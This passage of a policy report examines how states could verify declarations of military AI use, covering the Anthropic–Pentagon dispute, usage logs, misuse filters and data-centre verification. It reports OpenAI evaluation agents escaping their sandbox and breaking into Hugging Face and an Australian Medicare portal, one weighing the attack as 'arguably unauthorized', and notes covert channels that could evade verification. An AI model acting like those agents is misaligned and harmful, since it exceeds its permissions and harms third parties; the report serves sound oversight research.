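A foreign analyst can therefore name most of the suppliers and the broad kinds of work, but not the units, the model versions or the targets. Evidence on targeting is especially easy to misread. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the debate about AI and weapons of mass destruction has drawn attention away from surveillance and targeting, where militaries already use AI. Its examples include a proposal to use pictures from OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers recognise things on a battlefield, and Scale AI's pitch to American special forces for an "AI ammo-factory". These show what suppliers hoped to sell. The paper also acknowledges that the best-known targeting systems, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, are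 not foundation models, so a government that worries about Heron-3 would learn little from them.

Almost nothing is public about how frontier AI is used in nuclear command. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and said that some of the work would be on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Los Alamos designs and maintains weapons, which is separate from deciding to fire them. A few months earlier, the general then in charge of American nuclear forces had said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Neither statement makes clear whether a frontier model now sorts missile-warning data or drafts options for the president. China has released no comparable detail.

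### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public evidence about military use of a frontier model came from a dispute over what the military could do with it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because it considered today's models too unreliable for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it regarded that as a violation of their rights. After talks broke down, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

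Courts split over the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a California judge found one to be unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

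The litigation revealed facts that no register contains. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, recounts evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. A rival reading this would learn that the American military had considered an operation its supplier objected to, but not which operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. If a developer can't alter a deployed copy, it may not be able to see what the copy is doing either, in which case it could offer little evidence to anyone checking a declaration.

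The phrase the Pentagon wanted, "all lawful uses", would also make a declaration nearly useless. If it appeared in the purpose line of the cyber entry, the minister would learn only that the rival intended to obey its own law, as interpreted by its own lawyers. Anthropic's two exceptions would have told her more, though the one on surveillance protects Americans and only the one on autonomous weapons concerns foreigners directly.

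American policy has since moved further from letting suppliers set limits. Section 2(c) of the new White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Section 3(b) directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. There is a reasonable military case for this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But under this policy, the "controls" line in an American military declaration would describe rules that the government could change by itself. As Nguyen points out, the dispute left open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what a deployed model may do.

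### Chinese military interest in domestic models

The Belfer Center's study cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations without human help. In early 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, showed a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Procurement notices from Chinese military units have also mentioned DeepSeek's models. Like the American sales pitches, these examples are evidence of interest, but a university simulation doesn't show that military headquarters use such simulations to plan operations.

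Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, as the Belfer Center notes, so a lack of known contracts doesn't show that a company has no military customers. The armed forces also don't need a contract to use a model whose weights are public, because they can download it and run it on their own machines. No supplier is then in a position to object, sue or testify. Officials in Washington may reasonably feel that their side has already disclosed more than Beijing has, without getting anything in return.

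### Why governments defend the exemptions

Some of the reasons for these exemptions have nothing to do with secrecy. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and Recital 24 of the AI Act explains the exclusion by citing those treaties and international law on the use of force. The main purpose of these laws was to protect citizens from companies and their own governments.

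There are still reasons to keep even a model's name secret. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a military that relies on commercial models gives its adversaries more ways to attack it. If a rival knew that the Network Defence Wing ran Heron-3, its hackers could buy access to the civilian version and practise attacking it. They might also plant misleading text on websites that the developer was likely to use for training. Secrecy matters most for offensive cyber operations, which usually fail once the target knows which network the attacker is in.

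Governments also want to move quickly. In its memorandum, the Trump administration complains of "undue bureaucracy" under its predecessors and promises national-security staff the most advanced models "without delay". Section 4(e) directs the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including its "applications and uses". Washington is trying to learn by espionage roughly what a use declaration from Beijing would contain, while exempting the same information about itself. This is not unusual, and it could even help a declaration, because a government that collects such intelligence can compare a rival's statement with it.

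The exemptions only remove a government's duty to report at home on its military use of AI, and none of them forbids it to tell a rival. Secrecy law does stop officials from telling a rival, but a government can usually relax that law for its own purposes. Governments could therefore begin the remedies below without amending the AI Act or the American inventory rules.

### Partial remedies

The table applies four possible remedies to the cyber entry at Eastport.

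| Remedy | What the minister would receive about hall 2 | What it would still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Naming categories | "One military operator. Category: cyber operations." | Whether the work is defence or attack, its scale and its targets |
| Declaring what is not done | "No model here has access to nuclear command systems or foreign power grids." | Everything else the unit does |
| Confidential exchange | The full cyber entry, marked secret | Whatever the other state left out, and the entry itself from outsiders who might spot a mistake |
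| Neutral custodian | Confirmation that a sealed entry exists | The contents until someone opens it, and whether they are true |

The 2024 American framework is a partial precedent for naming categories of AI use. Its high-impact list included AI that writes or rewrites malicious software without enough human oversight. A reader in Beijing could infer that American officials thought this possible, but not that any agency was doing it, because the list covered uses that would need safeguards if they occurred. A declaration would also have to identify which categories were in use. States would find this easiest for uses everyone already assumes, such as intelligence analysis.

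Categories are also less informative when one model does many jobs. Section 2(b) of the new memorandum calls for technologies that support several missions across the national-security agencies where possible, and a model shared this way would fall under almost every category. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models, to protect military systems and limit the spread of AI weapons. Separation would also make categories more informative, since a model built for one job could be declared under one heading. Militaries would probably refuse, because they would lose the convenience of the best general models.

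Governments already declare some of the things they do not do with AI, which reveals less than describing what they do. The current American memorandum bars national-security agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. These promises are made to Americans and do little to reassure Beijing. The 2024 nuclear pledge is more useful to a rival, though neither side can observe whether the other keeps it.

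Cyber operations offer a better test. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American firms for a while, although the decline had started before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. They could make that accusation because victims sometimes find intruders in their networks. Violations of a promise to keep AI agents out of foreign power grids could sometimes be detected in the same way. Military planning leaves no trace in anyone else's network, so a negative declaration about it would be little more than a statement of good intentions.

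**Confidential exchange** lets a state tell a rival what it won't tell its public. During the arms talks that began in 1969, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked his side not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not cleared to hear about them. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data twice a year on the numbers and locations of their nuclear forces, while the public saw much less.

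The new American–Chinese dialogue might eventually handle such an exchange, but Zhao told The Indian Express that AI in nuclear command and other high-risk military settings was still an idea among experts, not an agreed government position. Secrecy would also remove a useful check, because journalists, company employees and academics can sometimes tell that a published entry is wrong but would not see this one. The rival receiving the entry would be the government most able to exploit it, so a state would probably include its intelligence analysts' use of AI and omit its hackers' use.

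A neutral custodian, such as a UN body or a third country, could hold the entry until both sides agreed to open it or a crisis made opening it worthwhile. In the simplest version, the declaring state takes the cyber entry on 1 March, adds a long random number, and puts both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the text. The random number stops the rival from testing guesses at the wording. The custodian publishes the fingerprint. If a foreign network is breached in June, the declaring state can reveal the entry and the random number, and the rival can confirm that the entry dates from March. In 2019 three researchers at Princeton proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear declarations, in which a state would hand over its whole declaration encrypted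 and unlock it in stages as inspections proceeded.

A dishonest state could seal a false entry. It could also deposit two entries for hall 2, one describing defence and the other attack, and later open whichever suited it. A rule of one entry per hall would prevent that, but only if the rival knew how many halls there were. A custodian who could read the entries would catch contradictions, but would also hold secrets that intelligence services wanted to steal.

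Of the four remedies, only the sealed entry asks a state to record an offensive cyber operation without revealing it at once. But a state that had carried out such an operation would have little reason to record it honestly, and even less to open the record later. If the other side demanded to see the entry during a crisis, refusing would look like an admission, even if the state was only protecting an unrelated secret.

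## Can logs and customer records show who uses a model and for what?

To test the Eastport declaration, a state would need something to compare it with. The cheapest source would be the customer records that companies selling access to AI models already keep for billing, for security and sometimes because the law requires it. Some of these records are relevant to the lines of the form that cover operator, class of user, purpose and controls.

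### The records that one query leaves

Suppose Heron-3's developer also sells access to businesses. An engineer at Larkfield, an invented security firm, sends the model the software from a common brand of router and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider in.

Larkfield opened its account months ago with a name, an email address and a phone number. It pays by card and has accepted the standard terms. It may also have had to show a government-issued identity document, which OpenAI has asked organisations for since April 2025 before they can use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. When the engineer's request arrives, the developer's servers record the time, the account's access key, the network address and the model version, and they may store the prompt and the answer. If the model works as an agent, running programs or opening web pages on its own, the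 servers also record its tool calls, the commands it issues to other software.

| Record | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity check | Who opened the account | Who is typing today, and on whose behalf |
| Payment | A payer whom some bank has checked | The payer's own client |
| Contract | What the customer promised, and any exceptions the developer granted | Whether the customer keeps the promise |
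| Request details | Model version, time, volume of use | The user's location, which a relay can hide |
| Prompt and answer | The task | What the user does with the answer |
| Tool calls | Which machines the model contacted, and what it did there | Whether their owners had agreed to it |

Tool calls are the most useful of these records. If Heron-3 only describes the flaw, the developer can see the text but not whether Larkfield sends it to the router's manufacturer or to an intelligence service. If Heron-3 goes on to log in to a router at a foreign ministry, the logs show the router's address. Even then, the ministry may have hired Larkfield to test its security, as organisations often do, and in the logs such a test looks like a real break-in.

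Customers also lie about who they are and what they are doing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. An intelligence service could presumably disguise its accounts at least as well. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 falsely told Claude that it was a security firm doing defensive tests, and it split its attack into small requests that each looked harmless. According to Anthropic, the group's sustained pattern of activity eventually revealed the attack.

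Developers have responded by giving more weight to who the customer is and less to the prompt. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, relaxes some restrictions on security work for people and organisations that verify their identity. That makes sense for a company trying to keep criminals out, but it would help the minister very little, because the Network Defence Wing is a genuine customer with a real contract and her doubt is about what the Wing does.

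### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

Developers use models to sort conversations because staff could not read millions a day, and customers would object if they did. Anthropic described its system, Clio, in December 2024. A model records a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and the task. Software then groups conversations with similar features, and a model instructed to leave out private details writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts see the groups, arranged from broad to narrow, but not the conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time.

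Real conversations are harder to classify. For its 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI compared its sorting software with human readers on a small sample of public conversations, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The software scored about 0.8 on whether a message concerned work but under 0.6 on its topic, where the readers agreed with one another even less. Part of the error therefore comes from the question itself, because people reading the same message often disagree about what it is for.

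Clio also drops groups with too few people in them, so that nobody can pick out an individual. This sensibly protects patients, but it would also hide a team of twenty officers among 40,000 doctors, and the minister cares mostly about the officers.

Developers run a different kind of software to catch forbidden requests. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of a filter aimed mainly at chemical weapons. The filter cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Those are good results, but a filter this accurate would still raise mostly false alarms in a search for rare cases. If a model handled ten million conversations a day, 100 of them might help an attack on a foreign network. A filter that caught 95 of these and wrongly flagged 0.38% of the rest would also flag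 about 38,000 innocent conversations, so roughly one flag in 400 would be right. Cyber misuse is probably harder to detect than work on chemical weapons, because a request to find a flaw in a router isn't suspicious in itself, unlike a request for nerve agent.

Such a filter is still useful to the developer that runs it, because the developer can follow up a flag by checking the account, its payments and its other requests. A foreign government would have only the totals that the developer's software produced from the developer's records.

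### How export officials check a stated use

Export controls are the closest existing practice to checking who uses a model and for what. A company that buys a precision lathe from abroad may have to sign an end-user certificate, in which it names the final user, states the purpose and promises not to pass the machine on without permission. The exporting government can investigate the buyer before it grants a licence. After shipment, it can also send an officer to check whether the lathe is at the location given in the certificate and what it is making.

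The US Commerce Department completed about 1,500 of these end-use checks in the 2023 financial year, then a record, and handled roughly 38,000 licence applications. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, completes a few hundred checks a year, and between a fifth and a third have typically ended unfavourably, for instance because the named buyer had never ordered the goods. Officials pick cases that already look suspicious, so the failure rate for all exports is presumably lower, though nobody knows by how much.

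A government that controls access can limit checks. China's commerce ministry, which arranges the visits and accompanies the American officers under a 2004 understanding, let very few go ahead for a long period up to 2022. That October the US Commerce Department announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company concerned would go on the department's list of buyers it could not verify, and after another 60 days could face much tighter restrictions. It put 31 Chinese organisations on the list the same day. By December the ministry had allowed enough visits for the department to remove 25 Chinese organisations.

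The threat worked because the Chinese companies wanted American goods. Washington and Beijing have no such leverage over each other's own models. If the Chinese army runs a Chinese model in a Chinese data centre, American suppliers have no shipment to withhold, and Beijing would raise only some suspicion by refusing a check. Export practice therefore fits best where one rival buys from the other, as when a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country.

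Records are patchy even for chips, which are easier to trace than queries because they have serial numbers and stay in one place. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024. The range is so wide because the sellers' paperwork looked proper.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers much as banks do, by collecting names, addresses, sources of payment and network addresses. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. Under it, officials would have learned who rented the chips, but what they were used for only in the case of very large training runs. Companies would not have had to report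 a customer who ran a finished model to look for flaws in a power grid.

### Models that leave no central log

The developer had a record of Larkfield's query because it went to the developer's servers. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer receives no such record. Journalists reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, Meta's downloadable model, for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence forbade military use. The evidence came from the researchers' own academic papers, and if they had not published, Meta would probably have had no way to find out.

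A copy of a model on a classified network leaves logs, but the government that runs the network holds them. The Anthropic dispute suggested that the developer may have no logs of its own to compare them with.

Selling a model through other companies splits the usage records between them. Amazon tells customers of Bedrock, its service for renting other developers' models, that those developers do not see the customers' prompts. The developer knows that Amazon sells its model, and Amazon knows which account is using it. If the account belongs to a company that has built the model into its own product, only that company knows who the users are. An investigator with legal powers could combine these records, but a foreign embassy could not.

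Companies also delete records over time. OpenAI normally deletes API customers' prompts and answers after 30 days, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. If a foreign government asked in September about a query from June, the text might be gone. The specimen declaration promises 12 months of logs, much longer than OpenAI normally keeps this text.

### Why operators would resist showing the logs

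People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the law in many countries protects such information. In November 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to give a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers suing it over copyright. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, even though the court's secrecy rules bound the publishers' lawyers. A government seems very unlikely to win a similar order to share conversations with a foreign intelligence service.

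Businesses have their own reasons to keep logs private, because their prompts contain unreleased software, drug candidates and merger plans. Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. A developer's logs would show a rival which industries depend on the model and what its engineers are trying to improve.

The logs are also an intelligence target. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telephone companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps, from which Beijing could learn whom the FBI was watching. A central archive built so that a checking state could inspect AI use would attract the same hackers, and it would hold the cyber unit's prompts, including any that name foreign networks. Coe and Vaynman describe this exposure problem for weapons inspections, but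 here a single theft could reveal the whole archive.

Some of these problems have technical remedies. Both sides could agree on sorting software, run it inside the declaring state's data centre and release only the totals. Operators can also link log entries with fingerprints like those on a sealed declaration, so that later edits can be detected. This would not expose an entry that was false from the start or a server the operator had left out, so proposals for checking AI agreements include measurements of the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests whistleblower programmes, which it describes as relatively simple and ready to use, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. An engineer at Eastport might know that hall 2 attacks foreign networks but fear what her government would do if she told foreigners.

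### Do developers know what their own models are doing?

Everything so far assumes that an honest operator could accurately report who uses its models and for what. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 put that in doubt. In both, OpenAI was using its own models on tasks it had assigned itself, so there was no fake account or middleman.

The attack on Hugging Face arose from a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control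 of a server that supplies software packages. The responders took the server offline, blocked the routes they knew of, and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, but agents got out again by another route the next day.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents only after an alarm about different activity on 19 July prompted an investigation. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

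The match came from comparing the victim's logs with the operator's. Two governments could do the same without opening their archives to each other, if the one that suffered a break-in sent the other the addresses and credentials it had found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that having the records was not enough. One team had seen agents passing messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the alarm on 5 July did not see the significance of this.

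The records were very good evidence of purpose once somebody read them. OpenAI stores the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and one agent had noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before weighing it against its goal. Human hackers seldom leave such a record. Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from the agent's behaviour, and an employee who helped to write its account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both sources suggest that a model was cheating on a test, not that one company was attacking another. The stored reasoning is the better evidence, but a foreign government would have to trust OpenAI for it, and written reasoning does not always match what drives a model's actions.

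*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that three outsiders spent at OpenAI investigating events from 26 June to 13 July. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The investigation was quick, and it is probably the closest anyone has come to inspecting a developer's logs. But OpenAI set the terms, as Fortune (2026) points out, and these excluded a separate compromise of its own infrastructure. A state checking a rival's use of AI would be unlikely to let the rival choose which dates to examine.

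The Australian case took much longer. OpenAI had given an experimental model a question about government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the events in order, using documents that the Australian government later released. The agent failed to get the information from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past runs begun after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email the following afternoon.

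| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connected it to its own models | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (up to 54 days) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| What led to the discovery | An alarm, then a comparison with the victim's records | A search of old records |

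Intruders of all kinds went unnoticed for a median of 11 days in 2024, according to the security company Mandiant. By that measure, nine days is ordinary and 54 is poor. Two cases from one company's research systems are weak evidence about the industry, and incidents that nobody has found yet would lengthen the average. OpenAI also argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. That may be right, but those safeguards would not help with a military copy whose operators had turned them off.

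In the Australian case, the victim could not rely on its own logs to reveal the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had missed it. If Canberra had asked Washington on 1 July whether an American model had entered its health systems, Washington would have answered no in good faith.

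ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that it spent the four weeks between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". The validation was incomplete. The email of 10 September said that the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September the company apologised in a fuller statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that statement said credentials were among the things the model retrieved. A government that had relied on the email would have left those credentials in use.

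Companies also choose what to mention. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, promised voluntary reports of misalignment and described six cases. It left out the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks. The Australian side was not eager for publicity either, and the head of information security at Services Australia wanted an agreement that neither side would announce anything without the other. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had also taken over a German community website and used it as a message board. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company acknowledged this only in September, after outside researchers and journalists had exposed it.

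Sometimes logs are missing. According to a notice on OpenAI's status page, a faulty setting introduced when engineers split up a service in November 2025 stopped some of the audit records that business customers use to see who did what in their accounts. OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of records, and it opened an incident in February 2026, after customers complained. An inspector who found a similar gap at Eastport would have to decide whether it was an accident or a cover-up, even though both would look the same.

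Companies can search records of past use, but doing so is expensive. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips to review around 50 petabytes of data. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations, Information Age reports. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic, whose models have also broken into other organisations' systems, searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site. How reassuring that is depends on how well its search software recognises such breaches, which the company's testimony did not establish.

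Detection seems to be getting faster. OpenAI now monitors its models for unauthorised internet activity while they train, and it told the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Two days would be quick enough to correct a declaration before a misunderstanding became harder to resolve, if the company also told its own government that quickly. Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report, which Australia is considering.

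## Can measurements at data centres confirm that the declared work is what is running?

The operator produces the logs, so a government that distrusts the operator will want evidence that the operator can't simply rewrite. Engineers have looked for such evidence in the chips, in the cables that carry data out of a data centre, and in the electricity supply. Much of this work aims at workload attestation, which is technical evidence, often cryptographic, that the chips ran the workload their owner declared.

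Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the checking into two tasks. The first is to show that declared work is as described, so that the named model really produced the outputs attributed to it and has the properties its owner claims. The second is to show that no large undeclared work is running, either in data centres the checking state knows about or in ones it doesn't. Nuclear inspectors make much the same distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. At Eastport, the checking state would want to know whether hall 1 really runs the January version of Heron-3, whether it runs anything else, and whether there is a hall 3.

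Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job if states built it fully.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Make each chip keep traces of what it ran | Unsolved technical problems, and a chip supplier that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
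| Physical sensors | Estimate total computing from signals such as power, while trusted chips re-run some of the declared work | Nobody has yet built the sensors or the trusted machines for this |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
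| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Three of the six layers rely on people and could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that the other three could still be circumvented until research advances a good deal. Their conclusions come from published work and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has tested the six layers together.

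The plan also covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end chips in use for several months. The limit is meant to keep inspectors from intruding on smaller activities. It suits an agreement about training frontier models, but the 180 chips that might serve a cyber unit at Eastport are far too few to be covered.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately adopts assumptions that make verification harder. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly get more out of each chip. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to govern even that work in detail. The last two assumptions describe hall 2 fairly well.

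Even so, they concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose checking hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted to run confidential tests. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years, because the devices move around and states guard them closely. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so their agreement is not fully independent. The Oxford forecast also concerns rules about computations, such as requiring a model to pass a safety test before release, and a state could follow every such rule and still use the model to attack another state's power grid.

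### Re-running a random sample

The most developed idea is to make the operator commit to its records before it knows which ones anyone will check. For every request, the operator stores the prompt, the answer, the model version and the settings, including the random numbers the model used to choose its words. It turns each record into a fingerprint with a hash function, as in the sealed declaration described earlier, and immediately gives the fingerprint to the checking state. Later, the checking state picks some fingerprints at random. The operator sends the matching records to a secure facility, where a trusted machine runs the same model on the same prompts and compares the answers.

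A checker can test training in the same way. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so a checker can pick a stretch between two saved copies, repeat it with the declared data and code, and see whether the result matches the later copy.

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and the checking state re-runs *k* of them. The chance of catching at least one false record is

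1 − (1 − p)^k.

If Heron-3 handles ten million requests a day and 10,000 of the records are false, *p* is 0.001, and each check has a 99.9% chance of landing on a true record. The chance that all 3,200 checks land on true records is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4%, so the checking state has a 96% chance of finding a false one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the same figures and notes that the total number of records makes no difference. With a billion requests a day, 3,200 checks would work just as well, provided one record in a thousand was still false.

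| False records among ten million | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1%) | Almost certain | About 300 |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 96% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 (0.01%) | 27% | About 30,000 |
| 100 (0.001%) | 3% | About 300,000 |

Sampling is therefore very good at catching widespread falsification but likely to miss rare false records. A cyber unit might need only a hundred requests to plan one break-in. Catching a false record of one of those requests on the same day would mean re-running about 3% of all traffic, which is expensive but not absurd. Repeated falsification is easier to catch. If the operator falsified 100 records every day, 3,200 daily checks would have about a 62% chance of exposing it within a month.

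An honest operator could also fail the comparison, because chips round their arithmetic and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which sometimes changes a word in the answer. A checker has to tolerate small differences or control the conditions. Runs can already match exactly if they use the same type of chip, the same software and the same group of requests processed together. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software in 2026 that gives identical results however requests are grouped, supposedly with little slowdown. Researchers have demonstrated re-running on their own machines, but no two rival governments are known to have tried it, and the facility that both would trust does not exist.

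The hospital's copy of Heron-3 and the Network Defence Wing's fine-tuned copy have different weights and often give different answers, so enough re-runs should show which copy was answering in hall 1. If the answers match the hospital's copy, the minister would have grounds to believe that the fine-tuned copy, which has its refusals turned off, stays in hall 2.

But the test detects only false records, so an officer's request to find a flaw in a foreign router would pass if the operator stored it accurately.

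### Fingerprinting what crosses the wires

Re-running declared work tests only the records the operator has disclosed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, proposes closing that gap by fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The design puts a device on every cable to the outside world, at a point where the operator has already decrypted the incoming traffic.

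A sender can fill some fields in a data packet, such as connection numbers, more or less freely, and could use them to pass a hidden message. The device first overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two states generate together, so that neither chooses them. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, since their timing could carry a message too. It then fingerprints the contents and sends only the fingerprints to the checking state.

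Neither state has to trust a processor that the other built. The fibre carrying the fingerprints passes through a splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light down a second path, so the declaring state can see exactly what its rival receives. The checking state can compare what goes in with what comes out in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues chose this design because it is hard to confirm that a chip has no hidden functions. A 2026 survey they cite, by Ilhan and colleagues, found no single method that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

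Months later, the checking state can pick any fingerprint and ask for the data behind it. If the declaring state can't produce matching data, it has not accounted for something that crossed the wire. The operator therefore has to keep everything it fingerprinted for as long as it wants to be able to prove compliance. A data centre like Eastport would have to store years of patients' questions to reassure a rival state.

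The device would make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it would not stop the work. It would also be useless if data could leave another way, so both sides would have to watch the building itself. The largest remaining gap comes from inexact re-running. As long as checkers tolerate small differences in a model's answers, those differences could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, about 40 megabits a second could escape this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running would shrink the gap, which is one reason the DeepSeek software matters.

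The design is still a proposal. The researchers' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built packet-cleaning equipment that works at that speed, and the researchers estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They say the design still needs testing, including by people who try to break it.

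### Asking the chips themselves

Chips can provide evidence of what software they run. Usually, the manufacturer places a secret key in each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware fingerprints the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with that key, and an outsider checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. The chip can also encrypt its working memory so that even the data centre's owner cannot read it. Security engineers call this confidential computing. Nvidia has offered a version since its H100 chip, mainly for customers who don't want their cloud provider to see their data.

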